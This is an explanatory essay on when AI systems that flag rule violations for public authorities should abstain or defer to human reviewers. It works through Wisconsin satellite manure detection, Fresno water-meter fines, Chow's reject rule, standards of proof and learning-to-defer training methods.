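# When AI systems that feed enforcement decisions should abstain or defer to humans

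## How AI outputs lead to enforcement, and what abstaining and deferring mean

Public authorities use artificial intelligence to search for rule violations that their staff would take years to find or would never find. The software analyzes satellite photographs, roadside camera images, meter readings or benefit records and produces *flags*, which indicate that a person, place or object may be violating a rule. For example, a flag might be a box drawn around a brown streak in a photograph of a snowy field. Some flags are only added to an inspector's list, while others lead to a fine, a stopped payment, an investigation or an arrest.

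The practice is spreading. In November 2026, China's environment ministry described a 2026–28 enforcement plan that combines linked data networks with automated identification of violations (崔, 2026, *Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement*). In the United States, the company City Detect puts cameras on garbage trucks and gives homes "Blight Scores" that can help cities catch code violations (DeGeurin, 2026, *Garbage trucks analyze thousands of homes with AI-powered cameras*).

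An authority that runs such a system must decide what happens when the output is doubtful. The system can *abstain*, which means it gives no verdict on the case, whether or not anyone else then looks at it. For example, if cloud covers a field, the software returns "no result" instead of "no manure". The system can also *defer*, which means it passes the case to a named person or team to decide. For example, a blurred photograph of a driver goes to an officer in the fines office. The *deferral policy* is the written rule for which cases staff act on, which they drop, which go to a person, and what happens to cases nobody can settle.

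### One flag, from image to appeal

*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025) follows a system of this kind through a season of use. In February and March, Wisconsin generally forbids large livestock farms from spreading liquid manure on any field, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground, because the waste runs off into streams and groundwater. In early 2023, the state's Department of Natural Resources received flags from the satellite system and handled them much as it handles citizen complaints.

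The process starts with images from a commercial satellite fleet, which photographs the farms almost daily at 3 metres per pixel. That is fine enough to show a dark stripe on snow but far too coarse to show who spread it. Bad weather left some places without a usable image on some days. The model also needs snow for contrast, and there was little that winter. When a system has no usable image, it should abstain and report that it has abstained. Otherwise the department may take the missing flag as a sign that the farm complied.

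Next comes detection. Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*, had trained students and research staff to draw boxes by hand around manure in satellite images, and then trained a model on those boxes. On a new image the model draws boxes of its own and attaches to each a *confidence score*, a number that may or may not be a true probability. In the Wisconsin trial, boxes that scored above 0.8 turned out to contain manure only about 35% of the time. (Calibration, the match between scores and outcomes, has a section to itself below.)

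The department then took only boxes that scored above 0.5 and lay on fields where a large farm had a permit to spread manure in other seasons. The 0.5 threshold came from a dry run on the previous winter's detections and reflected how many flags the staff had time to follow up and how many false ones they would accept. The system in effect abstained on a box that scored 0.4, because nobody at the department looked at it. Sending a box that scored 0.7 to the central office was a deferral.

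The central office did a *desk review*, in which a person checks each flag using only images and files. Staff kept the flags they thought more likely than not to be manure, using summer photographs of the same fields to help rule out shrubs, buildings and roads. The remaining flags went to regional specialists for a *field check*. Strictly, this means visiting the site to see whether the flagged thing is there, but these specialists sometimes contacted the farmers as well. They then worked towards a legal finding by asking when the manure was applied and which farm it came from.

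| Point in the process | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Satellite images processed | 40,995 |
| Flags sent to the department | 533 |
| Flags followed up in the field | 123 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 |
| Violation found | 11 |

The penalty follows the legal finding, and an appeal follows if the penalised person asks for one. Systems differ most in how much work people do between the flag and the penalty. Queensland uses roadside cameras to catch drivers who hold phones or wear no seatbelt. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million of them to reviewers at the company that owns the cameras. The state revenue office then checks each possible offence again before it issues a notice. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports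 that the process led to about 114,000 fines, or roughly one for every 24 assessments that people reviewed.

By contrast, in a 2018 trial covering part of the city, Fresno, California, let an hourly reading from a household's water meter trigger a warning or a fine for watering the lawn at a forbidden time, without an inspector's involvement. Browne, Gazze and colleagues ran the trial with the city and report it in *Man vs. Machine* (2023), which provides the best available evidence on what happens when an authority removes that human step.

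Abstaining and deferring happen before the penalty. An appeal also brings in a human, but only after the person has been fined, and the person has to start the process.

### How often flags are right

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real. In *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement*, Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020) checked 4,659 sites in North Carolina that their software had flagged as poultry farms, and 73% were poultry farms. The *base rate* is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that contain a real violation or, in a search for objects, the object sought. Large livestock farms appeared in about 0.4% of the image tiles covering the state.

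A low base rate lowers precision even when the detector is good. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 sites and 40 of them are in violation. A detector that catches 90% of real cases finds 36. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the innocent sites, that adds 199 false flags, and precision is 36 out of 235, or about 15%. Most enforcement searches have low base rates because most people are not breaking the relevant rule at any given moment.

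Wisconsin's figures fit the pattern. Of the 533 flags, 64 led to confirmed manure, a precision of 12%. Rothbacher and colleagues compare this with 0.16% for an image picked at random. That second figure is 64 divided by all 40,995 images, so it counts only manure that the system flagged and staff confirmed. The true base rate could well be higher.

A precision of 12% is tolerable if someone competent examines every flag. But a flag can formally go to a human without being properly examined. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output while overlooking or discounting evidence against it. For example, a reviewer sees a box around a dark patch and confirms that it is manure, although last summer's photograph shows a hedge in the same spot. *Rubber-stamping* is formal human approval of AI outputs without real examination, as when an official presses "confirm" on four hundred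 flags in one morning.

### Is it there, is it illegal, and who is responsible?

Judging whether a flag was correct involves at least three questions: whether the flagged thing is there, whether it breaks a rule, and who is responsible for it. People often treat these as a single question. The Wisconsin trial is unusually useful because it kept them separate.

Of the 64 fields with confirmed manure, 53 involved no clear violation. Roughly half of those 53 were on farms too small for the winter ban, which starts at 1,000 "animal units" (a measure of herd size). In the other 27, the manure had reportedly been spread before the ban began on 1 February, and older satellite images supported that account in at least 18 cases. The 533 flags therefore have a precision of 12% for detecting manure and 2% for detecting violations.

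Identifying who was responsible required yet another kind of knowledge. One specialist found solid manure on a field and ruled out the only large farm nearby, knowing that it produced liquid manure, which the satellite image could not have shown.

This matters when designing a deferral policy because a confidence score normally bears only on the first question. Rothbacher and colleagues compared the scores of lawful and unlawful spreading and found very little difference, though the comparison is rough because there were only eleven violations. In Wisconsin, a policy that penalised high-scoring cases automatically and sent low-scoring ones to a person would have penalised farmers for lawful spreading, and the scores would have been highest where the manure was easiest to see.

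The gap exists even where the sensor is nearly perfect. Browne and colleagues describe Fresno's water meters as giving perfect detection of violations. But a meter cannot distinguish a lawn sprinkler from water running indoors, so the city presumed that any household using more than 300 gallons in an hour was watering outside. The experiment randomly assigned some households thresholds of 500 or 700 gallons instead. Whether a household that used 400 gallons in an hour when outdoor watering was banned counted as a violator therefore depended on its assigned threshold.

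### Why enforcement differs from ordinary prediction

An authority that acts on a wrong flag uses the power of the state against somebody who has done nothing wrong, which is more serious than a shop losing a sale because it mispredicted what a customer wants. The person flagged did not choose the system and usually cannot leave it. Fresno did let households opt out of their assigned group, but those that did came under the strictest version of automated enforcement.

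The authority also has the burden of proving a breach, so the accused does not have to prove innocence. Automatic penalties tend to reverse this in practice, because the notice arrives first and the recipient then has to gather the evidence. This happens with late-filing penalties from Britain's tax office, HMRC, although they follow simple deadline rules and involve no AI. A partner at an accountancy firm, quoted in MoneyWeek's *Taxpayers urged to fight automated HMRC penalties as 20,000 win on appeal*, said the system can issue a penalty even when someone had a valid reason for missing the deadline. Accountants have an interest in encouraging appeals, but 20,000 is still a large number of penalties for people to have later withdrawn.

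The figure also covers only people who appealed. Many people who are wrongly penalised never do, because they don't know they can, the fine is too small to be worth the trouble, or they assume the computer is right. Some groups are probably also more willing to object than others. Evidence from Fresno suggests this, since wealthier households there complained more often to the water utility, although such complaints are not quite appeals. An authority that estimates its error rate from successful appeals will therefore put it too low, possibly by a lot, and will know least about its mistakes against people with the least time and money.

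Even a successful appeal may come too late. The Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains that Britain's welfare department can correct its own mistake "with full retrospective effect", which in principle repays the claimant in full. But JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* says a refund after a wrongful benefit sanction can take weeks or months. It also cites interviews with destitute people in which about half of those who had been sanctioned connected the sanction with being unable to afford basic essentials.

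### The case for automating, and the case against

These systems are worth the trouble because inspectors cannot enforce many rules alone. Stanford News (2019) reported that one environmental group needed more than three years to look through the images of a single state. Wisconsin relies heavily on citizens' reports and on farms reporting themselves, although many fields are not visible from the road, as Isthmus noted. That approach produces one or two known cases of illegal winter spreading in a typical year, while the satellite trial produced eleven in two months.

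Fresno had five part-time inspectors for about 114,500 households. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households broke the watering rules at least once, and the city punished 0.4% of violations. Enforcing rules this rarely is unfair in its own way, because it punishes only the few people an inspector happened to pass. It also lets the harm continue, whether that is a drained reservoir or a polluted well, as does any system that abstains too readily.

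Consistency is the other usual argument for automation. Human inspectors do vary. Rothbacher and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of health inspectors, reporting independently on the same inspection, disagreed 60% of the time. Software applies one rule to everybody, but that rule depends on who wrote the code. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each automated the same speed limit for the same recorded drive. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a minute of speeding was one offence or many, which a police officer does without noticing. Automation has the benefit of making enforcement uniform within one system, but it also applies any mistaken reading of the law to everyone at once.

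Automated penalties can change behaviour. In the Fresno trial, which randomised households across the city for three months, they raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to about 14% and cut violations by 17%, but also raised complaints and disputes by 1,102%. The city suspended penalties for twelve days in August to work through the backlog of calls, later weakened the rules, and finally adopted new ones that all but outlawed automated enforcement. Other cities may react differently, and Fresno had been fighting over water meters for years. But the trial does show that making violations easy to detect shifts work to other people, in this case those who answered the phones.

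This evidence supports automating the search for violations much more strongly than automating the penalty. Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that enforcement is triage and that its early steps need not be 100% accurate. When a satellite flags a possible oil spill, for instance, a surveillance aircraft still goes out to confirm it. That seems right as long as the later steps actually happen, but they take a lot of work. Wisconsin's staff doubted that the system was worth adopting as it stood, because they had followed up many flags and found few violations.

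### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Several kinds of research help determine when a system should abstain or defer, but each has limits. Decision theory and the mathematics of learning to defer (training a model together with a rule that decides whether the model or a human handles each case) can identify the best rule, but only if someone specifies how harmful each kind of error is and how accurate the human is. Calibration studies test whether scores match outcomes on data where the truth is known, and the match may fail in a new place or season. Experiments on reviewers can isolate the effect of showing people an AI output, though usually in a simplified task with no real penalties. Records from working systems show how often officials overrule the software, but not whether the officials were right. Public inquiries reconstruct in detail how people were harmed, but because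 they follow scandals, they cannot give the rate at which systems fail. Satellite programmes with field checks come closest to measuring precision in real use, but they seldom measure what the satellites missed, because few inspectors visit fields that weren't flagged. Legal sources establish what an authority must do, which may differ from what its staff have time to do.

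## Error costs and the decision to penalise, dismiss or send to review

An early mathematical answer to when a machine should decline to decide came from work on reading printed characters, some of which were hard to recognise because of worn print or electrical noise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in decision theory. The designer assigns a cost to each possible outcome in advance, and the machine chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. One possible response is to refuse to read the character, which also has a cost, such as a clerk's time.

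In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every wrong answer costs 1 and every refusal costs c. If p is the probability that the right answer is "yes", answering "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − p and answering "no" has an expected cost of p. The machine should refuse when both exceed c, which happens when p is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers "yes" if p is above 0.8, answers "no" if p is below 0.2, and refuses in between. If c is more than 0.5, the machine should never refuse, because the more likely answer has an expected cost of at most 0.5.

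In enforcement, a wrongful penalty and a missed violation are not equally bad, so they need separate costs. If the system abstains and nobody then reviews the case, the authority has in effect dismissed it, with the same expected cost as a deliberate dismissal.

### Three choices and their costs

Let p be the probability that this person committed this violation. Let W be the cost of a wrongful penalty, M the cost of a missed violation and R the cost of a review. For now, assume that reviewers always find the truth. The expected costs are:

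- Penalise: (1 − p) × W
- Dismiss: p × M
- Review: R

Review has a lower expected cost than dismissal when p is above R/M, and a lower expected cost than a penalty when p is below 1 − R/W. The case should go to a person when p is between those two values.

Suppose a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation and a review is a fifth as bad, so W = 10, M = 1 and R = 0.2. With no reviewers, the authority should penalise when p is above W/(W + M), or 0.909, and otherwise dismiss. With perfect reviewers, it should send them every case with p between 0.2 and 0.98.

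Adding good reviewers puts more people under scrutiny, because most of the review band consists of cases that the authority would have dismissed if it had no reviewers. At p = 0.5, for instance, dismissal has an expected cost of 0.5 and review costs 0.2. Review does protect the accused when p is between 0.909 and 0.98, where they would otherwise have been penalised automatically.

R should therefore include the whole cost of a review, including the part that falls on the person under review. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) analyses the equivalent choice in legal proceedings, where a tribunal can end a case, let it continue or sometimes impose liability at once. Continuing produces more information but takes the defendant's time and money, whether or not the defendant did anything wrong. If an inspection is disruptive enough to raise R from 0.2 to 0.5, the review band narrows to 0.5–0.95.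 R also stays fixed only while reviewers have spare time, because after that each new review displaces another.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers confirm every real violation but also wrongly confirm a fraction f of the innocent cases. The expected cost of review becomes R + f × (1 − p) × W. Comparing this with the other two options gives a lower limit of (R + fW)/(M + fW) and an upper limit of 1 − R/((1 − f)W). The example costs then give these bands:

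| Innocent cases wrongly confirmed | Values of p to send to a person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 to 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.733 to 0.975 |
| 50% | 0.867 to 0.96 |
| 80% | none |

The band disappears once f reaches 78%. Beyond that point review has no benefit, and the authority should go back to the single threshold of 0.909.

The lower limit moves much more than the upper one because a careless reviewer can penalise somebody whose case the authority would otherwise have dropped. At p = 0.5 and f = 20%, review has an expected cost of 1.2, more than twice that of dismissal. Missing real violations matters far less with these costs. If reviewers miss 20% of them but never confirm an innocent case, the band is still about 0.25 to 0.96. An authority assessing whether its reviewers are useful should therefore first measure how often they approve false flags. The experiments on reviewers give some idea of this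 rate.

### From a flag to a probability

The rule depends on p, which depends on the base rate as well as the detector. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sites are in violation, and a detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, so its precision, which is p for a flagged site, is about 15%. With the example costs, penalising all 585 sites would cost 4,950, reviewing them perfectly would cost 117, and dismissing them would cost 90. The authority should drop the flags or find better evidence, even though the detector classifies most sites correctly.

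Odds make the effect of the base rate easier to see. This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a violating site as an innocent one (90% divided by 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. If 2% of sites are in violation instead of 1%, p rises to 27%, which is high enough to send the flag to review. When perfect review is available, a flag would justify an automatic penalty only if about 73% or more of all sites were in violation.

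Intuition about conditional probabilities tends to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes an expert who testifies that an unrelated person would have a 5% chance of matching blood from a crime scene. Some listeners commit the prosecutor's fallacy and conclude that a defendant who matches is 95% likely to be the source. If the probability that the defendant was the source was 1% before the match, it is about 17% afterward.

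A second flag on the same site would raise p from 15% to 77% if the second image were fully independent evidence. But a hedge that looks like manure in one image will probably look like manure in the next, so the second flag adds less than that calculation suggests. The same encyclopedia entry describes a similar error in the British case of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died. A paediatrician took the chance of one cot death in such a family, 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million. This treated the deaths as independent, although shared genes or home conditions could make both more likely. The court convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal later reversed the conviction.

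An authority also cannot use the confidence score as p. In Wisconsin, 35% of the boxes scoring above 0.8 contained manure, and one in six confirmed fields involved a violation. Multiplying these rates gives a p of about 6%, which is below the example's review band, even though a score of 0.8 is well inside it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

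An error in the estimated probability p changes the decision only if it moves the case across a threshold. Under perfect review, for example, a case goes to a person whether p is 0.4 or 0.8.

Sometimes, though, there is no usable p. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case is ambiguous when the available information cannot settle it, and more training data may not help. For example, a photograph of manure on snow does not show who spread it. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or conditions have changed. The model may still give it a high score, so a threshold on the score will not reliably catch it. The paper describes a separate filter that screens out such inputs before they reach the model. An enforcement system should abstain on novel cases,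 just as it should when cloud hides a field.

### Standards of proof as cost ratios

Courts have long made the same comparison between two kinds of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that wants to minimise expected cost should find against the defendant when p/(1 − p) is greater than W/M, where p is the probability that the defendant is liable or guilty, W is how bad it is to find against a defendant wrongly, and M is how bad it is to find for one wrongly. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for p is 0.5, which corresponds to the civil standard of the balance of probabilities, or "preponderance of the evidence" in the US. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9.

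That is close to what many judges understand by "beyond reasonable doubt". *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) cites a survey of US federal judges whose answers averaged about 90% for that standard and 75% for the intermediate standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. Many courts and commentators resist giving a number. A W/M ratio of ten thus puts the example near the criminal standard, which may be too strict for a parking fine and too lax for an arrest. With the civil ratio of one and the same cost of review, the band for perfect reviewers is 0.2 to 0.8, as in Chow's rule.

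A case that meets the standard of proof may still be worth reviewing. At p = 0.95, the example case clears the 0.909 threshold, but penalising it automatically has an expected cost of 0.5, whereas a perfect review costs 0.2. Where a good review has a low cost, the threshold for an automatic penalty should therefore be higher than the standard for the final decision.

A violation also has several elements, and p must be the probability that all of them hold. Suppose it is 70% likely that the brown streak is manure and, independently, 70% likely that the farmer spread it after the ban began. Each element passes the civil threshold of 50%, but the probability of both is only 49%. Common-law courts generally accept a claim once each element meets the standard, even if the elements are jointly improbable, which legal theorists call the conjunction paradox. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*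 (Cheng, 2013) avoids the paradox by treating the civil standard as a ratio between the probabilities of competing accounts instead of an absolute threshold. This may describe trials better, but the joint probability seems the safer guide for an automatic penalty, since no opposing party has yet put forward an alternative account.

Kaplow's deeper objection to standards of proof based on p is that they ignore how penalties change behaviour. Penalties deter harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones that might be mistaken for them, which Kaplow calls chilling. A farmer might stop spreading manure lawfully in January for fear of a penalty in February. On Kaplow's account, the authority should keep lowering the evidence it requires as long as the extra deterrence does more good than the extra chilling does harm. Both effects depend on how many people are close to changing their minds,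 which p does not measure. The best threshold could therefore correspond to almost any probability of guilt, just as a vaccine can be worth having against a disease that fewer than one person in a thousand would catch.

Kaplow's analysis also implies that p will shift once enforcement begins. If penalties deter violations, the base rate falls and a larger share of the remaining flags are false, to the point that with perfect deterrence every penalty would be a mistake. Stricter proof can even increase the number of wrongful findings, because weaker deterrence leads to more offences and more investigations, so more innocent people are investigated.

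Kaplow concedes that the evidence needed to calculate the best threshold is not readily available, so the three-way rule remains more practical. But an authority that uses the rule should include lost deterrence in M and chilled activity in W, and should re-estimate p after the first season of penalties.

### Can these costs be compared?

Many people will object to the number 10. A family that loses its income through an official mistake has suffered an injustice, and it is not obvious that any number of missed violations amounts to an injustice. It may therefore seem to be the wrong kind of thing to weigh against missed violations on a single scale.

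One reply is that officials who decide consistently are already using a threshold. Kaplow imagines cases that differ only in p. To be consistent, an official who penalises at one value of p must penalise at every higher value, and if the official dismisses at another value, must also dismiss at every lower one. Considering more cases between the two values narrows the gap to a single threshold, which implies a cost ratio even if nobody has written it down. I find this convincing as an argument for publishing the ratio, but it does not show that the ratio is morally right or that the two harms are amounts of the same thing.

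Refusing all trade-offs means making W infinite, so the authority can never penalise automatically. Some people would welcome that. But if reviewers sometimes confirm cases against innocent people, the authority cannot penalise after review either, because some risk of injustice always remains. Few people want that result, and anyone who supports enforcement by fallible people has accepted some of that risk.

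Many decisions do not depend on the exact ratio W, and disagreement about it matters most where reviewers are unreliable. A case at p = 0.5 should go to a perfect reviewer whether W is 1, 10 or 1,000. If reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of innocent cases, the case should still go to review when W is 1, but the authority should dismiss it when W is 10.

### High probability without individual evidence

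Another objection is that a high p is not enough to justify a penalty, even if p and the error costs are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two standard examples. In one, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. Any spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it would be odd if the organisers could win a lawsuit against one chosen at random. In the other, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think nobody should be convicted on that figure alone.

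Some defenders of probability thresholds say the intuition is a bias, because courts convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who are often wrong. Some US appeal courts have also accepted a DNA match from a database search as sufficient proof of guilt without other evidence, although its force is largely statistical. Other defenders reply that when a case rests on one statistic, the lack of other evidence is suspicious and should itself lower p. This reply works where an investigator could have looked further, but not in the prisoners example, which rules out any further evidence.

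The legal theorist Christian Dahlman argues that penalties based only on group statistics give nobody an added incentive to obey the law, because they fall equally on those who obeyed and those who did not. For example, a spectator who paid for a ticket would face the same lawsuit as one who climbed the fence.

AI flags vary widely in how directly they reflect what happened in the particular case. A satellite image of manure on a field is direct evidence, because the streak would probably be absent if nobody had spread any. A risk score based on a farm's size, county and past inspections is much closer to the rodeo, since this year's conduct may not affect it at all. Fresno's meters fell in between, because the reading belonged to the household but the presumption of outdoor watering was a generalisation. Risk scores like the farm's can reasonably direct inspectors. However high p is, though,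 they should not lead to a penalty until somebody has found evidence about the particular case, which a reviewer who sees only the score cannot supply.

Even when a flag is based on individual evidence, the probability of a violation also depends on the group's base rate. With the detector above, a flag means a 15% chance of a violation in a district where 1% of sites are in violation, and 49% where the rate is 5%. Under the example costs and perfect review, the authority would drop the case in the first district and investigate in the second, on identical evidence. An innocent person in the second district would face more scrutiny because of what the neighbours do, and if the districts differ by ethnicity or income, scrutiny will differ between those groups too. Using one base rate for everybody would remove that difference, but the authority would knowingly be using less accurate values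 of p.

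## Learning to defer: training a system to choose between itself and a human

The calculations above used the same error rate for reviewers on every kind of case, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. An officer with last summer's photographs can easily rule out a hedge, but may do no better than the software on a field in deep shadow. Learning to defer uses records of past human decisions to estimate where the human tends to be right, and trains the deferral rule on those estimates.

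*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer and gave a medical example. Suppose a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A system that defers whenever the model is unsure would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide.

### The loss and the ideal rule

In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, each training record contains the information available to the software (x), the true answer (y) and the human's answer (m). The human may also have had information that is missing from x. The system has a classifier h, which gives the answer h(x), and a deferral rule r. If r(x) = 1 the case goes to the human, and if r(x) = 0 it stays with the classifier. The loss on one case is:

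(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × (1{m ≠ y} + c)

Here 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, whether the system or the human gives it, and asking the human adds c. The goal of training is to find the h and r with the lowest average loss.

The ideal rule comes from comparing the two options for a given x. A classifier that keeps the case should give the most probable answer, and its expected loss is then 1 minus the probability of that answer. If the human takes the case, the expected loss is 1 minus the probability that the human is right, plus c. The system should therefore defer when:

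P(human is right, given x) − c > P(model is right, given x)

This can give the opposite result from deferring whenever the model is unsure. Suppose c = 0.05 and the system has two fields to judge:

| | Field in deep shadow | Dark patch on clear snow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is right | 60% | 85% |
| Chance that the officer is right | 55% | 97% |
| Officer's chance minus cost of asking | 50% | 92% |
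| Rule that defers below 80% confidence | Defer | Keep |
| Ideal rule | Keep | Defer |

The confidence rule has a total expected loss of 0.65 on the two fields, compared with 0.48 for the ideal rule. The officer's time is wasted on the shadowed field but useful on the clear one, where the summer photographs would reveal a hedge.

A system that keeps a case can dismiss it instead of issuing a penalty. Suppose the model's 60% is the probability of a violation in the shadowed field, and the officer is equally likely to err whether or not there is one. With the earlier example costs (10 for a wrongful penalty, 1 for a missed violation and 0.2 for a review), the expected cost is 0.6 for dismissal, about 2.3 for review and 4 for an automatic penalty, so the authority should dismiss the case. If both kinds of error had the same cost, the classifier would have predicted a violation, so an enforcement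 version of the loss needs a separate cost for each.

Madras and colleagues show that if the human is equally reliable on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older method of rejecting cases at a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule. Learning to defer has an advantage only where the human's reliability varies and the input x helps predict that variation.

The main test used criminal justice records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Because real decision data were hard to get, a second neural network simulated the human. The simulated human had an extra fact about each defendant and an error rate of 24%, against 29% for the model. In one version, the researchers made it less reliable by flipping its decisions on younger defendants 30% of the time. The trained system then deferred less often on younger defendants, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the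 model or the simulated human alone.

In another version the simulated human was heavily biased by race, and the system compensated by deferring at different rates for the two racial groups. This made the overall results fairer by the study's measure. But an authority that copied this approach would be using race to help decide whose case a person reviews, which many people would reject even if it reduced the disparity in penalties.

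### Replacing a loss that cannot be trained directly

Training usually works by making small changes to a model's parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. Most small changes alter no decisions, so the loss above stays flat until a decision flips, then jumps. Because it rarely provides a direction for training, designers use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real one.

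A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also gives good decisions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define two such guarantees. *Bayes consistency* means that as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, so does the real loss, provided the designer can choose from all possible functions. In practice, designers choose from a limited set H, such as neural networks of a certain size. *Realizable H-consistency* guarantees that if some system in H has zero real loss, minimising the surrogate within H will find such a system. Zero loss means that the classifier is right on every case it keeps and that deferring the rest adds no loss.

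A surrogate can have either property without the other. These properties are best understood as checks that the training objective is not itself a source of error. They cannot be used to determine how much data is enough or how the system will perform in the future, and a system with zero loss is unlikely to exist in enforcement.

Mozannar and Sontag adapted cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so the network gives each ordinary answer and "defer" a share q, and the shares add up to 1. The surrogate loss is:

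−log q(y) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer)

The first term rewards a large share for the true answer, and the second rewards a large share for deferral only on records where the human was right. With ideal training, the share for each answer is its probability divided by 1 + P(human is right), and the share for deferral is P(human is right) divided by the same number. Because the denominators match, the option most likely to be right has the largest share, so the surrogate is Bayes-consistent.

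For the dark patch on clear snow, ignoring the cost of asking, the shares are 0.43 for "manure", 0.08 for "no manure" and 0.49 for "defer". The system correctly defers. To recover the officer's reliability, the designer divides the "defer" share by the sum of the other two, which gives about 0.97 using the unrounded shares.

This last step can produce impossible probabilities. If imperfect training pushes the deferral share up to 0.6, the same division gives the officer a 150% chance of being right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such values on 39.4% of 10,000 test photographs, using a simulated expert who was good at half the categories and poor at the rest. Their method instead makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each answer, and another for whether the human will be right, so the estimate of human reliability always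 lies between 0 and 1. The estimate's average calibration error was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the original method when values above 1 were cut to 1. The new method was no less accurate, but its probabilities for the different answers do not have to add up to 1.

A system can route a case correctly even when its reliability estimate is 150%, because "defer" still has the largest share. But nobody could use that estimate to compare costs or explain to an appeal tribunal why a case did or did not go to an officer.

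### Training the two parts together or separately

*One-stage* training fits the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can be less accurate on cases the human handles well and more accurate on the others. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the benefit with two groups of cases, a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line, and a human who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither, whereas one trained with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

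*Two-stage* training takes a finished classifier and trains only the deferral rule. This gives up some specialisation but is probably better for a public authority. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that one-stage training leaves the classifier weakest on the cases meant for people. If staff are ill or the queue is full, those cases may go back to the classifier. An authority can prevent this by abstaining when no reviewer is free, but its model would still perform badly by design on part of the caseload. A separately trained classifier is also easier to test before anyone relies on it, and the authority can retrain the deferral rule when staff change without changing the classifier.

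### Several reviewers with limited time

Most authorities have more than one reviewer, and the ideal rule extends easily to several. The system identifies the reviewer most likely to be right on the case and defers if that person's chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the model's.

Training such a rule is harder. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier one-stage surrogates for several experts were Bayes-consistent but not realizable H-consistent. Their 2025 paper gives a family of surrogates that are realizable H-consistent and proves that one of them is also Bayes-consistent. For two-stage training, it proves both properties for two experts, and for more experts under further assumptions.

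A surrogate with good guarantees can still work badly in training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that when five reviewers all got a training case right, the cross-entropy surrogate gives that case six times the weight it would have if none of them had. Easy cases can therefore dominate training, and adding reviewers who duplicate each other makes this worse. One proposed remedy credits only the correct reviewer with the highest current score. But that pushes down the scores of the other correct reviewers, and a specialist in a rare kind of violation may end up with no cases.

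Their own method predicts each reviewer's reliability separately from the classifier's answer and from the other reviewers. It beat the cross-entropy surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons on a benchmark of clothing photographs. Clothing photographs differ greatly from enforcement cases, but an authority with one manure specialist among twenty general inspectors could easily face the problem the method addresses.

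Limits on reviewers' time also change the rule. If one reviewer can take 50 cases a day, the authority should rank cases by how much review would improve the expected result and send the top 50, which is equivalent to raising c until only 50 cases qualify. With several reviewers, the system has to assign a whole batch at once, because giving the best analyst an easy case may use up time needed for a hard one.

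The closest tests to enforcement come from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created a dataset in which 50 simulated analysts review synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. They ran 300 scenarios that varied the analysts' workload, absences and habits. A simple method declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. Two other methods predicted each analyst's mistakes and used those predictions to assign cases.

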